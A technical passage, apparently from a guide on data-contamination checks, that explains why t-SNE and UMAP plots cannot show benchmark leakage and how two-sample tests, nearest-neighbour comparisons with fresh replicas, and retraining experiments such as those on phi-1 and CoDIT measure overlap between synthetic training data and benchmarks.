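The opposite error arises when language or format separates texts that pose the same problem. Training on Chinese translations of MMLU greatly inflated Llama 2's score, yet one of the embedding models that Yang and colleagues tried was very poor at matching such translations to the originals. A plot made with that model would probably have shown widely separated Chinese and English clouds, even though the entire test had leaked. A difference in format can also hide a match. A short Python function that subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 and multiplies the result by 2 contains the whole calculation of the ducks question, but an embedding model may place it with other programs.

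A developer can test for this by adding known duplicates to the plot. For example, they could translate 20 test items into the language of the training data, or rewrite them in its format, and include them from the start. If the duplicates land in the training cloud, far from their originals, language or format is enough to explain the separation, so the separation is not evidence against leakage. The same test works for the disjoint code clouds in *AIDE*.

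### What the proofs establish

Better settings would not remove all of these ambiguities. Bergam and colleagues prove that very different datasets can have exactly the same t-SNE plots. Their proof rests on the fact that t-SNE's neighbour probabilities do not record absolute closeness. Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies all of a text's weights by the same factor:

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + c) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−c / 2σᵢ²)

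The factor cancels when t-SNE turns the weights into probabilities, so the same σᵢ still gives the chosen perplexity and the loss for every layout stays the same. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also leaves the loss unchanged, because σᵢ scales by the same constant.

The effect on clusters can be measured with the silhouette score. For each point,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The score for a dataset is the average over all points, and it approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them. The score is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 into √101, about 10.05, and 2 into √104, about 10.20. The score falls to about 0.015, which means there are hardly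 any clusters left, but the possible t-SNE plots are identical.

For embeddings of length 1, a dataset with cosine similarities between 0.20 and 0.90 would have the same plots as one with the same pattern compressed into the range from 0.500 to 0.507. The plots preserve only which texts are closer to a given test item than others. Every test item has a closest training text, whether or not the item leaked, so this order alone cannot reveal a leak.

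This argument applies only partly to real embeddings, because an exact match can require almost as many dimensions as there are texts, and embeddings usually have far fewer. But Bergam and colleagues did show the effect with measured data from 2,638 blood cells. They constructed an artificial dataset with the same order of neighbours but much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from that of the original data. Reducing the data with PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact equality, but in their experiments datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

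UMAP behaves similarly. Its link weights depend on how much farther away each neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding the same amount to every distance (not to every squared distance) leaves the weights unchanged. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the two cell datasets, the clusters looked much the same but appeared in different positions.

A tiny change in the data can also produce a completely different plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two layouts t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from datasets whose distances are almost identical. When they very slightly changed the distances between 200 equidistant points, t-SNE produced strikingly different shapes. Synthetic problems written from a single template may also be nearly equidistant, because every pair is about equally similar. Clusters in their plot might then reflect trivial differences, such as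 the characters' names.

### Outliers and a single added point

A plot can also overstate coverage, because t-SNE places isolated texts close to others. Each text's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are, so even a text unlike all the others keeps a fixed minimum attraction to them. If its dot moved far away, the corresponding probabilities in the plot would fall below that minimum, and the gradient would pull the dot back.

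Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE limits how extreme an outlier can appear. They measure extremeness as the width of the widest empty strip separating the outlier from all other points, divided by the diameter of those other points. In a large t-SNE plot this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever it was in the original data, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. In one experiment they plotted 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay apart from the rest in the full data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the others.

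A test item that resembles nothing in the training data may still appear among the training dots. This weakens any claim that a cloud of synthetic data "covers all" of a test. UMAP is no safer, since it tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE usually left them at the edge.

A point in the middle of the data causes the opposite problem. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them into two clusters. When they added one point at the average position of the rest, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, points are typically about 1.4 times as far from one another as from their average, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of their neighbour probability. The PCA plot hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several could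 distort its clusters.

The effect was harder to produce with real text. Bergam and colleagues embedded 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and added 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. These points could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters. Nobody has shown that ordinary training texts behave like the artificial points, though documents that mix many subjects might. The result is still a reason to check whether a few texts are neighbours of almost all the others.

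### Limits of any flat picture

A newer projection method would not solve the problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) gives theoretical evidence that any projection to a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

Suppose a teacher model writes 100 variants of one seed question, and each variant is more similar to the seed than to any other variant, which is easy to arrange in a high-dimensional embedding. In a two-dimensional plot, at most six dots can share the same nearest neighbour, because any two of them must be at least 60 degrees apart as seen from it. At least 94 variants will therefore be closer to some other dot than to the seed, and a reader who looks for a variant's source by finding the closest dot will usually pick the wrong text.

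In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that researchers in these fields often misread such plots too. A familiar error is to treat the distance between two clusters as a measure of how different they are. Cashman and colleagues also found that researchers often use the same plot both to confirm what they expected and to suggest new hypotheses, which can lead to bias. The two readings in *AIDE* are an example of that risk.

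### What plots do well

These results concern what can go wrong, and several of the datasets behind them were built to show it. There are also positive theorems. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents one that guarantees t-SNE will keep clusters separate if they are separated well enough in the data. The required separation depends on how weak the links between clusters are compared with the links inside them. Bergam and colleagues accept such results and describe t-SNE as provably good at showing clusters that exist. They object to inferring from clusters in the plot that the data contain equally strong clusters. Not all real clusters meet the theorems' conditions, and Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work on well-clustered datasets that t-SNE failed to separate even after reasonable tuning.

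Under the guarantee, a properly run t-SNE should separate the benchmark from the training data if they form two well-separated clusters. Thorough mixing in the plot is therefore evidence against a gross mismatch of subject or format. It is not reliable evidence about a handful of unusual test items, which do not form a cluster and which t-SNE may have placed among points they do not resemble.

t-SNE's insensitivity to an added constant can also help it show groups that random noise nearly hides, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In one of Bergam and colleagues' experiments, two clusters stayed visible as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, although the distances between points became almost equal.

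Plots are most useful for finding groups of texts to read. Take the same 500-item benchmark and 10,000 training problems, but suppose the developer's program wrote 50 variants of each of 40 test items. At a low perplexity, many of these families would probably appear as small islands with a test dot inside, and reading a few texts from each would expose the leak within minutes. A leak's visibility depends on the number of copies per item, not the number of items affected. This leak affects only 8% of the test, while the one in the earlier example affected 40% and was invisible.

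An island does not prove leakage either. Variants of legitimate seeds also form islands, and a test item may fall among them because the benchmark's two splits contain similar questions. Other islands may be refusals, text in a second language or boilerplate that should have been removed before embedding. A false cluster does little harm if someone reads its contents next, but it can do real damage if it goes straight into a paper as a finding. Damrich and Hamprecht likewise advise against taking insights from UMAP at face value and call for experiments to validate them.

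It also helps to check whether an island exists in the data or only in the drawing. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, divide t-SNE and UMAP into a step that computes which texts are neighbours and a step that draws them. The drawing cannot recover a group that is missing from the neighbour links, while a group that is present in the links but absent from the plot points to a fault in the drawing. They propose a precision score for each text, which is the share of its link weight that goes to texts with the same label. If the 500 test items were evenly mixed with the 10,000 training problems, this share would average about 5% for a test item. A share of 80% would mean that the test items are linked mainly to one another in the embedding, though the reason might still be format.

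Colour can restore some of the lost information. *t-viSNE* lets the user colour each dot by 1/σᵢ, which shows how crowded its surroundings were before t-SNE evened them out. For a leakage check, colouring each test dot by its cosine similarity to the nearest training text would be more useful. In the 40% example, most of the 200 leaked items should then stand out, provided the embedding model places the rewordings close to the originals. The similarities would be the evidence, and the plot would help the reader find which items to check.

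### Conclusions that a plot permits

*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks closeness between neighbours as the most trustworthy feature of the map, followed by cluster membership. Large distances can show that two items are unrelated, but not how unrelated. This order is sensible, but calling closeness "reliable" is too generous for a leakage check, because two neighbouring dots may be nothing alike even though they are probably among each other's nearer neighbours in the embedding.

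For training data and a benchmark, the common claims fare as follows:

| Claim | What a plot can contribute |
|---|---|
| The two share a general subject and format | Reasonable support, if they mix in repeated runs and an unrelated reference set stays apart |
| The training data lack a whole category of test items | A good lead, if those items form their own cluster in repeated runs and planted duplicates land beside their originals |
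| The training data cover every test item | Very little, because isolated items are drawn among the others |
| One dataset is broader than another, or closer to the test | Almost nothing, because areas and long distances depend on the method; the comparison belongs in the full embedding space |
| The training data contain duplicates of test items | Places to look; somebody still has to read the pairs |
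| The training data contain no duplicates of test items | Nothing, whether the clouds mix or separate |

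## Measuring similarity between the two datasets without a plot

Many of the problems with plots come from reducing embeddings to two dimensions. A program can instead compare the datasets in the full embedding space and return a number. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same source.

### Training a classifier to separate the datasets

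Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that needs little statistics. The developer labels each text as benchmark or synthetic, shuffles them all, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ (over held-out texts i) 1[predicted label of i = true label of i]

Here n is the number of held-out texts, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. If both sets come from the same source, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the accuracy has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 500 held-out texts, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so 54% is 1.8 standard deviations above chance and 90% is 18 above. The two sets should be the same size, because with 10,000 synthetic examples and 500 test items, a classifier that always answers "synthetic" would be right 95% of the time.

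However, the classifier can use any difference between the datasets to tell them apart. If the teacher model ends every synthetic question with "Show your work", accuracy will approach 100% even if every one of those questions is a reworded test item. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the examples the classifier labels with most confidence, which should expose such giveaways. Once the developer has removed them, benchmark questions that are still easy to recognize may belong to a category missing from the training data.

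Accuracy near 50% can also be misleading, because small samples hide real differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate chance of detecting a difference:

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where ε is the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 1/2, z is 1.645 for a 5% rate of false alarms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true accuracy is 55%, a test on 500 held-out texts detects the difference 72% of the time. With 100 texts, which is about what a benchmark the size of HumanEval allows, it does so only 26% of the time.

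### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, requires no classifier. It is the largest difference between the two datasets' averages that any function from a certain family can produce. In practice it comes down to average similarities between texts, which a kernel supplies. The usual kernel is the bell-shaped curve from t-SNE, but with one width σ for all texts: k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). For training examples x₁ … xₙ and test items y₁ … yₘ, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the estimate

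MMD² = (1/n(n−1)) Σ (over i ≠ i′) k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + (1/m(m−1)) Σ (over j ≠ j′) k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − (2/nm) Σ (over i, j) k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two training examples, 0.62 between two test items and 0.58 between a training example and a test item. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.06. If both sets had the same source, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

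Whether 0.06 is large depends on the kernel, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that values from different kernels are not comparable. A common rule, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) discusses, sets σ to the median distance between texts. A permutation test then supplies the missing scale. The program pools the texts, assigns the two labels at random, recomputes MMD² and repeats this many times. The p-value, in the form that *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses for bacterial DNA, is

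p = (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles reach 0.06, p is 5/1000, or 0.005.

According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), a permutation test controls its rate of false alarms at any sample size. This assumes that the texts are independent draws, which synthetic texts often are not. For example, 100 variants of each of 100 seeds make 10,000 texts but carry little more information than 100 independent texts, so the test will raise too many false alarms. Using one variant per seed avoids this.

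Large samples create a different problem, because a synthetic dataset nearly always differs from a human-written benchmark in some respect, and with enough texts the p-value will be tiny. A tiny p-value then only confirms a difference that was already expected, without measuring whether it matters.

### The share of test items within reach

Nearest-neighbour precision and recall come closer to what a developer wants to know about coverage. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, devised them for generated images. (They are unrelated to the precision and recall of a duplicate detector.) Each training example t gets a sphere whose radius rₖ(t) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the training data. Recall is the share of test items that fall inside at least one sphere:

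recall = (1/|S|) Σ (over s in S) 1[‖s − t‖ ≤ rₖ(t) for at least one t in T]

where T is the training set and S the test set. Precision reverses the roles, so it is the share of training examples that fall inside a sphere around some test item. High recall with low precision would suggest that the training data include everything in the benchmark and a lot besides.

The spheres are the weak point because an isolated example can have a very large one. A stray recipe among arithmetic problems might have its third-nearest neighbour at a distance of 1.2, so its sphere would contain every test item with a cosine similarity to the recipe above 0.28. *Rarity Score* (2022) notes that isolated examples inflate recall in this way. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case, in which a "generated" dataset containing only the two real examples that are farthest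 apart can have perfect precision and almost perfect recall, since the sphere around each reaches the other.

Crowded examples have the opposite effect. Suppose a teacher model wrote 100 variants of a test item in its own style, all within 0.2 of one another but 0.4 from the original. The spheres around the variants would be too small to contain the original, so the item could count as not covered by the synthetic data despite its similarity of 0.92 to the variants.

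Both numbers rise with k. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 with 50,000 images from each source, but benchmarks are much smaller. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes drawing the spheres only around the real examples, which keeps a stray training example from inflating the result. But the items in a small benchmark are widely spaced, which makes their spheres large, so nearly every sphere may contain an example from a big training set.

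Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data where the right answer was known. Every measure failed many of the checks. All depended on dataset size, many even at around 10,000 examples, and all missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none can show whether a dataset is good in absolute terms, though some can help to rank datasets. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, apply nearest-neighbour precision and recall to text embeddings of synthetic test data for AI agents, and find that no single measure is sufficient. For a coverage check, reading the test items outside every sphere is more informative than quoting a recall figure such as 87%.

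### Why a few hundred duplicates hardly register

In the earlier example of 500 test items and 10,000 synthetic problems, reworded copies of 200 test items make up 2% of the training data. Replacing 2% of one dataset can change the accuracy of the best possible classifier by at most one percentage point. That is less than half the standard deviation of the accuracy measured on 500 held-out texts.

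The effect on MMD can be calculated too. As *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) sets out, MMD is the distance between two averages, μ_T for the training data and μ_S for the test, in a space that the kernel defines. If a share c of the training data is replaced by texts distributed like the test items, the distance becomes

‖(1 − c)μ_T + cμ_S − μ_S‖ = (1 − c)‖μ_T − μ_S‖

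With c = 0.02, MMD² falls by 4%, from 0.060 to 0.058. Better coverage would also lower MMD², so even a larger drop would be ambiguous.

Recall may not change, because many of the leaked items were probably already close enough to ordinary training examples to count towards it. Cutting the training data to the size of the benchmark would also remove most of the copies, as it does when making a balanced plot.

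Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, showed experimentally that similarity measures can miss copying. They used a simple generator that adds random noise to its training points, and reduced the noise until its output almost exactly repeated those points. The results barely changed for the Fréchet distance (which compares the averages and spreads of two datasets), a comparison of counts in regions, and an older form of precision and recall. A version of MMD with an additional fresh sample also missed the copying. Only the result of a nearest-neighbour test changed noticeably, and only slightly.

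The example contains five million pairs of a test item and a training example, of which 200 are leaks. Those 200 will barely affect any average over all pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore start with the closest training texts for each benchmark item, but their search lacks a baseline for how close the nearest text would have been without any leak.

### Comparing the public test with a fresh replica

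A fresh replica, meaning a new test set that matches the benchmark but was not available when the model was trained, provides that baseline, as the fresh problems do in a plot. The developer finds the training example nearest to each public test item and each replica item, then compares the two sets of similarities. If the training data are equally close to both test sets, the closeness probably reflects coverage. If they are closer to the public test, leakage becomes a likely explanation.

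The comparison adapts Meehan and colleagues' data-copying test, which uses three samples: a model's training data, the model's output and fresh real data. If the output is systematically closer to the training data than the fresh data are, the model is copying. In a leakage check, the fine-tuning data are the training data, the public test replaces the model's output and the replica replaces the fresh data.

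Here are invented values for six items from each set:

| Test set | Cosine similarity of each item to its nearest training example |
|---|---|
| Public test | 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66 |
| Fresh replica | 0.78, 0.75, 0.72, 0.69, 0.67, 0.63 |

The public item is closer to the training data in 26 of the 36 possible pairs of a public item and a replica item, or 72%. If the two sets were equally close, this figure would be about 50%. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test, calculates how often chance alone would produce a count at least this high. Of the 924 ways to divide the twelve values into two groups of six, 111 give the public group a count of at least 26, so p is 0.12, but six items per set are too few for a conclusion.

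For more than about 20 items per set, Meehan and colleagues use a normal approximation:

Z = (U − nm/2) / √(nm(n + m + 1)/12)

where n and m are the sizes of the two sets and U is the number of pairs in which the public item is closer. (They count the opposite pairs, so copying makes their Z negative.) Suppose the public test has 500 items, 200 of them leaked, and the replica has 300. If every leaked item is closer to the training data than any replica item, and the other public items are no closer than the replica, then U is about 105,000 out of 150,000. The expected value without leakage is 75,000 and the standard deviation is 3,164, so Z is 9.5. A leak that a plot could not show is now unmistakable.

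The rank test can still miss a smaller leak. With only 25 leaked items, U is about 78,750 and Z is 1.2, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. The test uses the similarities of all the items, so the 475 ordinary ones dilute the effect of the 25 leaked ones. Counting the items at the top of the range works better here. If 3 of the 300 replica items (1%) have a similarity above 0.85, about 5 of the ordinary public items should as well. Adding the 25 leaked items gives 30 of 500, or 6%. A difference this large would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

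Meehan and colleagues had a related problem. A generator can copy its training data in one region and stay too far from it in another, and the two effects cancel out. They therefore divide the data into clusters, run the rank test within each and average the Z values. Every cluster needs enough fresh data, and in one experiment, with 50 fresh images per category, they could form only three clusters. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) argues that copying can still average out within a cluster, or occur in regions that the clustering does not isolate. Leaked test items scattered over many topics would be an example, so the high-similarity pairs still need to be read, whatever the result of the rank test.

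Looking at the middle and the top of the distribution together helps to separate the possible explanations. The numbers in this table are again invented:

| Median similarity (public / replica) | Share above 0.85 (public / replica) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | Little coverage and no close copies |
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 1% / 1% | Coverage |
| 0.71 / 0.70 | 6% / 1% | Duplicates of a small part of the test |
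| 0.76 / 0.70 | 4% / 1% | Imitation of the benchmark's style, or a poorly matched replica |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Variants of GSM8K's training questions will resemble its test questions more than they resemble a replica, because the same project produced both splits. This shifts the whole similarity distribution even if nobody used a test item, whereas a few duplicates would raise the top of the distribution and leave the median almost unchanged.

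Equal closeness does not rule out duplicates, either. If a benchmark consists of elementary programming exercises, a large training set will contain accidental duplicates of many public items and many replica items. The comparison cannot detect these because they affect both sets. They would also raise the scores on both, so the public score could still be a fair estimate for new exercises of that kind.

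This method largely cancels out the effect of training-set size because it compares both test sets with the same training data. Kazdan and colleagues found that nearest neighbours get closer as a dataset grows, so anyone comparing two *training* sets this way should first cut them to the same size.

### The retro-holdout study

The result now depends on how well the replica matches the benchmark. Two-sample tests are better suited to checking this than to finding leakage, because a good replica should be indistinguishable from the original. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a replica on this principle in *Benchmark Inflation* and called it a retro-holdout, meaning a held-back test set written after the benchmark's release.

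The researchers replicated part of the Misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions meant to lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. They left out the "adversarial" questions, which the benchmark's creators had selected by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version was no longer available, so nobody could repeat the selection. People wrote all the new questions without help from language models, basing each one on a randomly drawn original.

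The replica had to pass four tests at the 5% level:

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy for three models from before TruthfulQA's release | −1.3 ± 2.8, −1.2 ± 7.4 and −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Accuracy of a classifier (BERT, a small language model) at telling the sets apart | 53.7 ± 3.26% | 50% |
| People picking the one replica question out of three | 31.3 ± 7.1% | 33.3% |
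| Permutation test on the average cosine similarity within each set | p = 6.67% for the original, 93.48% for the replica | Above 5% |

GPT-4 picked out the replica question 28% of the time, no better than people did. The first test uses models that could not have trained on the benchmark, so a difference between their scores on the two datasets would indicate a difference in difficulty. But these models are weak, and a weak model can score the same on two datasets that differ only in their hardest questions. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the models worked examples and several guesses.

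Passing means only that the tests found no significant difference. The uncertainty was seven or eight points for two of the three models, so the tests could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. The replica also came close to failing the embedding test. Haimes and colleagues revised the replica until it passed, so the results are weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt would have been.

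Haimes and colleagues used UMAP plots in those revisions but not in the tests. The plots helped them find topics that one set covered and the other did not, alongside lists of the most similar pairs and histograms of similarity within each set. One histogram showed that the original questions were slightly more alike than the new ones, so they examined word frequencies. They also looked at which words the BERT classifier relied on, but this analysis often picked out the final full stop, and simple counts of words and word pairs were more useful.

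They then gave both sets to twenty models of the time, some of which scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the replica. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues attribute gaps beyond the statistical uncertainty to direct or indirect exposure to the public benchmark, but the scores do not show whether this was leakage or benchmaxxing. An earlier study had asked the same three models to fill in a hidden answer option from TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 reproduced it exactly in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%. Mistral 7B therefore had the most exact matches but the smallest gap, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

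The replica is now reliable only for models whose training data end before January 2024, when parts of it went online. The standard it set is also hard to meet. Fifty published questions from GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K, failed both the classifier test and the embedding test, although their writers had taken care to match the original. In a comparison of distances to training data, even a small mismatch like this could look like a small leak.

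### How much depends on the embedding model

Except for the classifier and the tests of difficulty and human judgement, every measure described here starts from fixed embeddings, so changing the embedding model changes the numbers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that which texts get similar embeddings depends on the task the model was trained on. A model trained to match questions with relevant passages may place all egg-selling problems close together, even if they require different arithmetic.

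Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten embedding models on 500,000 scientific papers. The models gave largely similar arrangements of whole disciplines, with an average agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, compared with 0.63 for randomly formed groups. They gave much less similar results for individual papers. Among papers from the same discipline and period, two models shared on average only 8 of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours. In a search of 400,000 papers from all disciplines, they shared 17.5%, or about 4 of 25.

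Embedding only the titles, instead of titles and abstracts, replaced 71% of the neighbours, about as many as switching models did (69%). One model's length limit truncated almost half of the papers. Comparisons of breadth were also unreliable. For 81% of pairs of disciplines, at least two models consistently gave opposite results for which discipline's papers were more spread out, although many of these differences were small.

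*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a consistent but more reassuring result. Its UMAP plots of text from four families of language models looked much the same with either of two large, recent embedding models. Both results suggest that the broad arrangement of topics stays similar when the embedding model changes. But a leakage check depends on the nearest neighbours, which are the least stable part of that arrangement.

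Treny Ortega's figures probably overstate the problem for close duplicates. Most of the ten models are several years old, and four were never trained to compare whole documents. A paper's 25th neighbour may also be barely closer than its 40th, so small changes reorder the list. A lightly reworded test item, however, should be clearly closer to the original than other items are in any competent model. Results are more likely to differ between models for duplicates that share a calculation but not a setting, such as the melon question and the ducks question.

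It is therefore worth repeating the comparison with two or three embedding models, setting any cut-off from the replica's distribution under each model. The public test should remain closer to the training data than the replica does, and the same public items should rank as the closest matches. If some items rank that high under only one model, someone should read those pairs before calling them a leak.

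## Testing whether the overlap caused the gain

Establishing whether overlap raised a score requires comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the overlap. Such a model usually does not exist, so researchers approximate the comparison in four ways. They delete the overlapping examples and retrain, train separate models on the data near the benchmark and the data far from it, test the finished model on a fresh replica of the benchmark, or give every model the same training on the task before comparing scores.

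### Deleting the overlap and retraining

If a model scores as well when fine-tuned without the overlapping examples, they were not necessary for its score. A lower score means either that the overlap contributed to the original result or that the deletion removed something else useful.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, ran this experiment on phi-1, Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter programming model. They had fine-tuned it on CodeExercises, about 880,000 short Python exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote in the format of HumanEval. This raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. A 13-gram search flagged four HumanEval problems, all false alarms.

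The researchers then looked for looser matches. They compared the code's embeddings and its syntax trees, which record a program's structure and ignore variable names and comments. They kept the embedding cut-off fixed and lowered the required match between syntax trees from 0.95, which removed 42,500 exercises (5%), to 0.80, which removed 354,000 (40%). They retrained phi-1 on what remained and compared it with StarCoder, a model twelve times its size. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved. A problem counts as matched if the full CodeExercises set contained a close match for it.

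| Required match | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 matched | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| | 93 unmatched | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| | All 164 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 41.5 |
| 0.80 | 116 matched | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| | 48 unmatched | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| | All 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

The retrained model's total score was higher than StarCoder's at every setting, even with 40% of the exercises removed. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude from this that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance.

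Another reading is suggested by the fact that phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder at the 0.95 setting came from problems that resembled its fine-tuning data. Phi-1 solved 17 more of these matched problems than StarCoder (a 24-point lead) and 2 fewer of the unmatched ones (a 2-point deficit).

But StarCoder, which had not trained on CodeExercises, also did much better on the matched problems, solving 57.7% of them against 29.0% of the rest. GPT-3.5 probably wrote common, easy exercises more often than unusual ones, so the matched HumanEval problems are likely to be easier. StarCoder's 29-point difference is a rough measure of how much easier. phi-1's difference was 55 points, which leaves 26 that difficulty does not explain. The groups are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for those 26 points, since their standard error is about 10 points, assuming the results are independent. phi-1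 does seem to have been unusually good at problems like its exercises. That could still be coverage, since 880,000 short exercises should help most with short exercises of familiar kinds.

Retraining barely helps to distinguish coverage from leakage here. At the 0.95 threshold, the total stayed at 83 problems because the retrained model solved five fewer matched problems and five more unmatched ones. The loss is what one would expect if the close matches had helped, but the gain has no obvious cause other than chance, which could also explain the loss. At 0.80, phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank from 15 problems to 6. Gunasekar and colleagues call the remaining margin large, but it is less than one standard error on a test of this size. The drop in phi-1's score is also ambiguous, because a model trained on 40% fewer exercises might do worse whichever exercises were removed. Retraining after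 deleting 354,000 *random* exercises would have shown how much of the drop was due to the smaller dataset. This would have taken little compute, since fine-tuning phi-1 took seven hours on eight graphics processors.

A removal experiment tests only the overlap that its filter finds. The phi-1 filter could catch paraphrases, but it would probably have missed an exercise whose solution had a different structure, such as a recursive function instead of a loop. Gunasekar and colleagues also pruned only the fine-tuning data. During pretraining, phi-1 had learned from public code and from textbooks written by GPT-3.5, and either could have contained versions of HumanEval problems.

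The paper's best evidence that phi-1 had learned to program comes from 50 deliberately unusual problems, which a separate team wrote without access to CodeExercises. GPT-4 graded the models' answers, and phi-1 scored 52%, up from 37% before fine-tuning. The exercises therefore added 15 points on problems that could not have leaked, compared with about 22 on HumanEval. The scales differ because GPT-4 gave partial credit, but memorizing HumanEval solutions could hardly produce such a gain. phi-1's lead over StarCoder nearly disappeared on the new problems. StarCoder scored 51%, although the paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher. On HumanEval, StarCoder had trailed phi-1 by 17 points without the helpful prompt that raised its score to 41.5%. The exercises probably did make phi-1 a better programmer, but HumanEval exaggerated its advantage over StarCoder.

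### Filtering chat instructions

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, applied the same design to chat data. Their method, CoDIT, has a teacher model answer 250,333 instructions that people had typed to chatbots. It favours words that the finished teacher finds much more likely than its merely pretrained version does. Students trained on the answers beat students trained on other public datasets on three benchmarks where a language model grades the replies. Many of the benchmarks' prompts also appeared among the instructions:

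| Benchmark | Prompts | Exact copies | Character match of at least 0.8 | Cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 26 | 41 | 37 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 191 | 314 | 258 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 2 | 21 | 7 |

The character match is based on shared runs of 13 characters. Ichinose and colleagues deleted every instruction that scored 0.8 or higher on it and retrained a Llama model on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset. CoDIT's lead over the best rival fell from 38 to 34 points in AlpacaEval win rate and from 17 to 13 points on WildBench. They conclude that the overlap does not account for CoDIT's advantage.

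The conclusion is probably right, but the filtering result is not the best evidence for it. Only 21 WildBench prompts had a match. Even if training had raised the replies to all 21 from the lowest possible score to the highest, the average would have risen by less than four points. After filtering, CoDIT's lead also shrank about as much on WildBench as on AlpacaEval, which had far more overlap to remove. The smaller training set may explain why the lead shrank, since CoDIT lost two thirds of its examples while its closest rival on WildBench lost less than a tenth.

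The paper's main comparison is even more convincing. The same teachers answered the same instructions with CoDIT and in the ordinary way, so any leaked prompt was in both training sets. For one teacher and student pair, the student scored 54.1 on WildBench when trained on the CoDIT answers and 48.3 when trained on the ordinary ones. A developer who wants to know whether a *method* works can often hold the overlap constant like this instead of trying to remove it.

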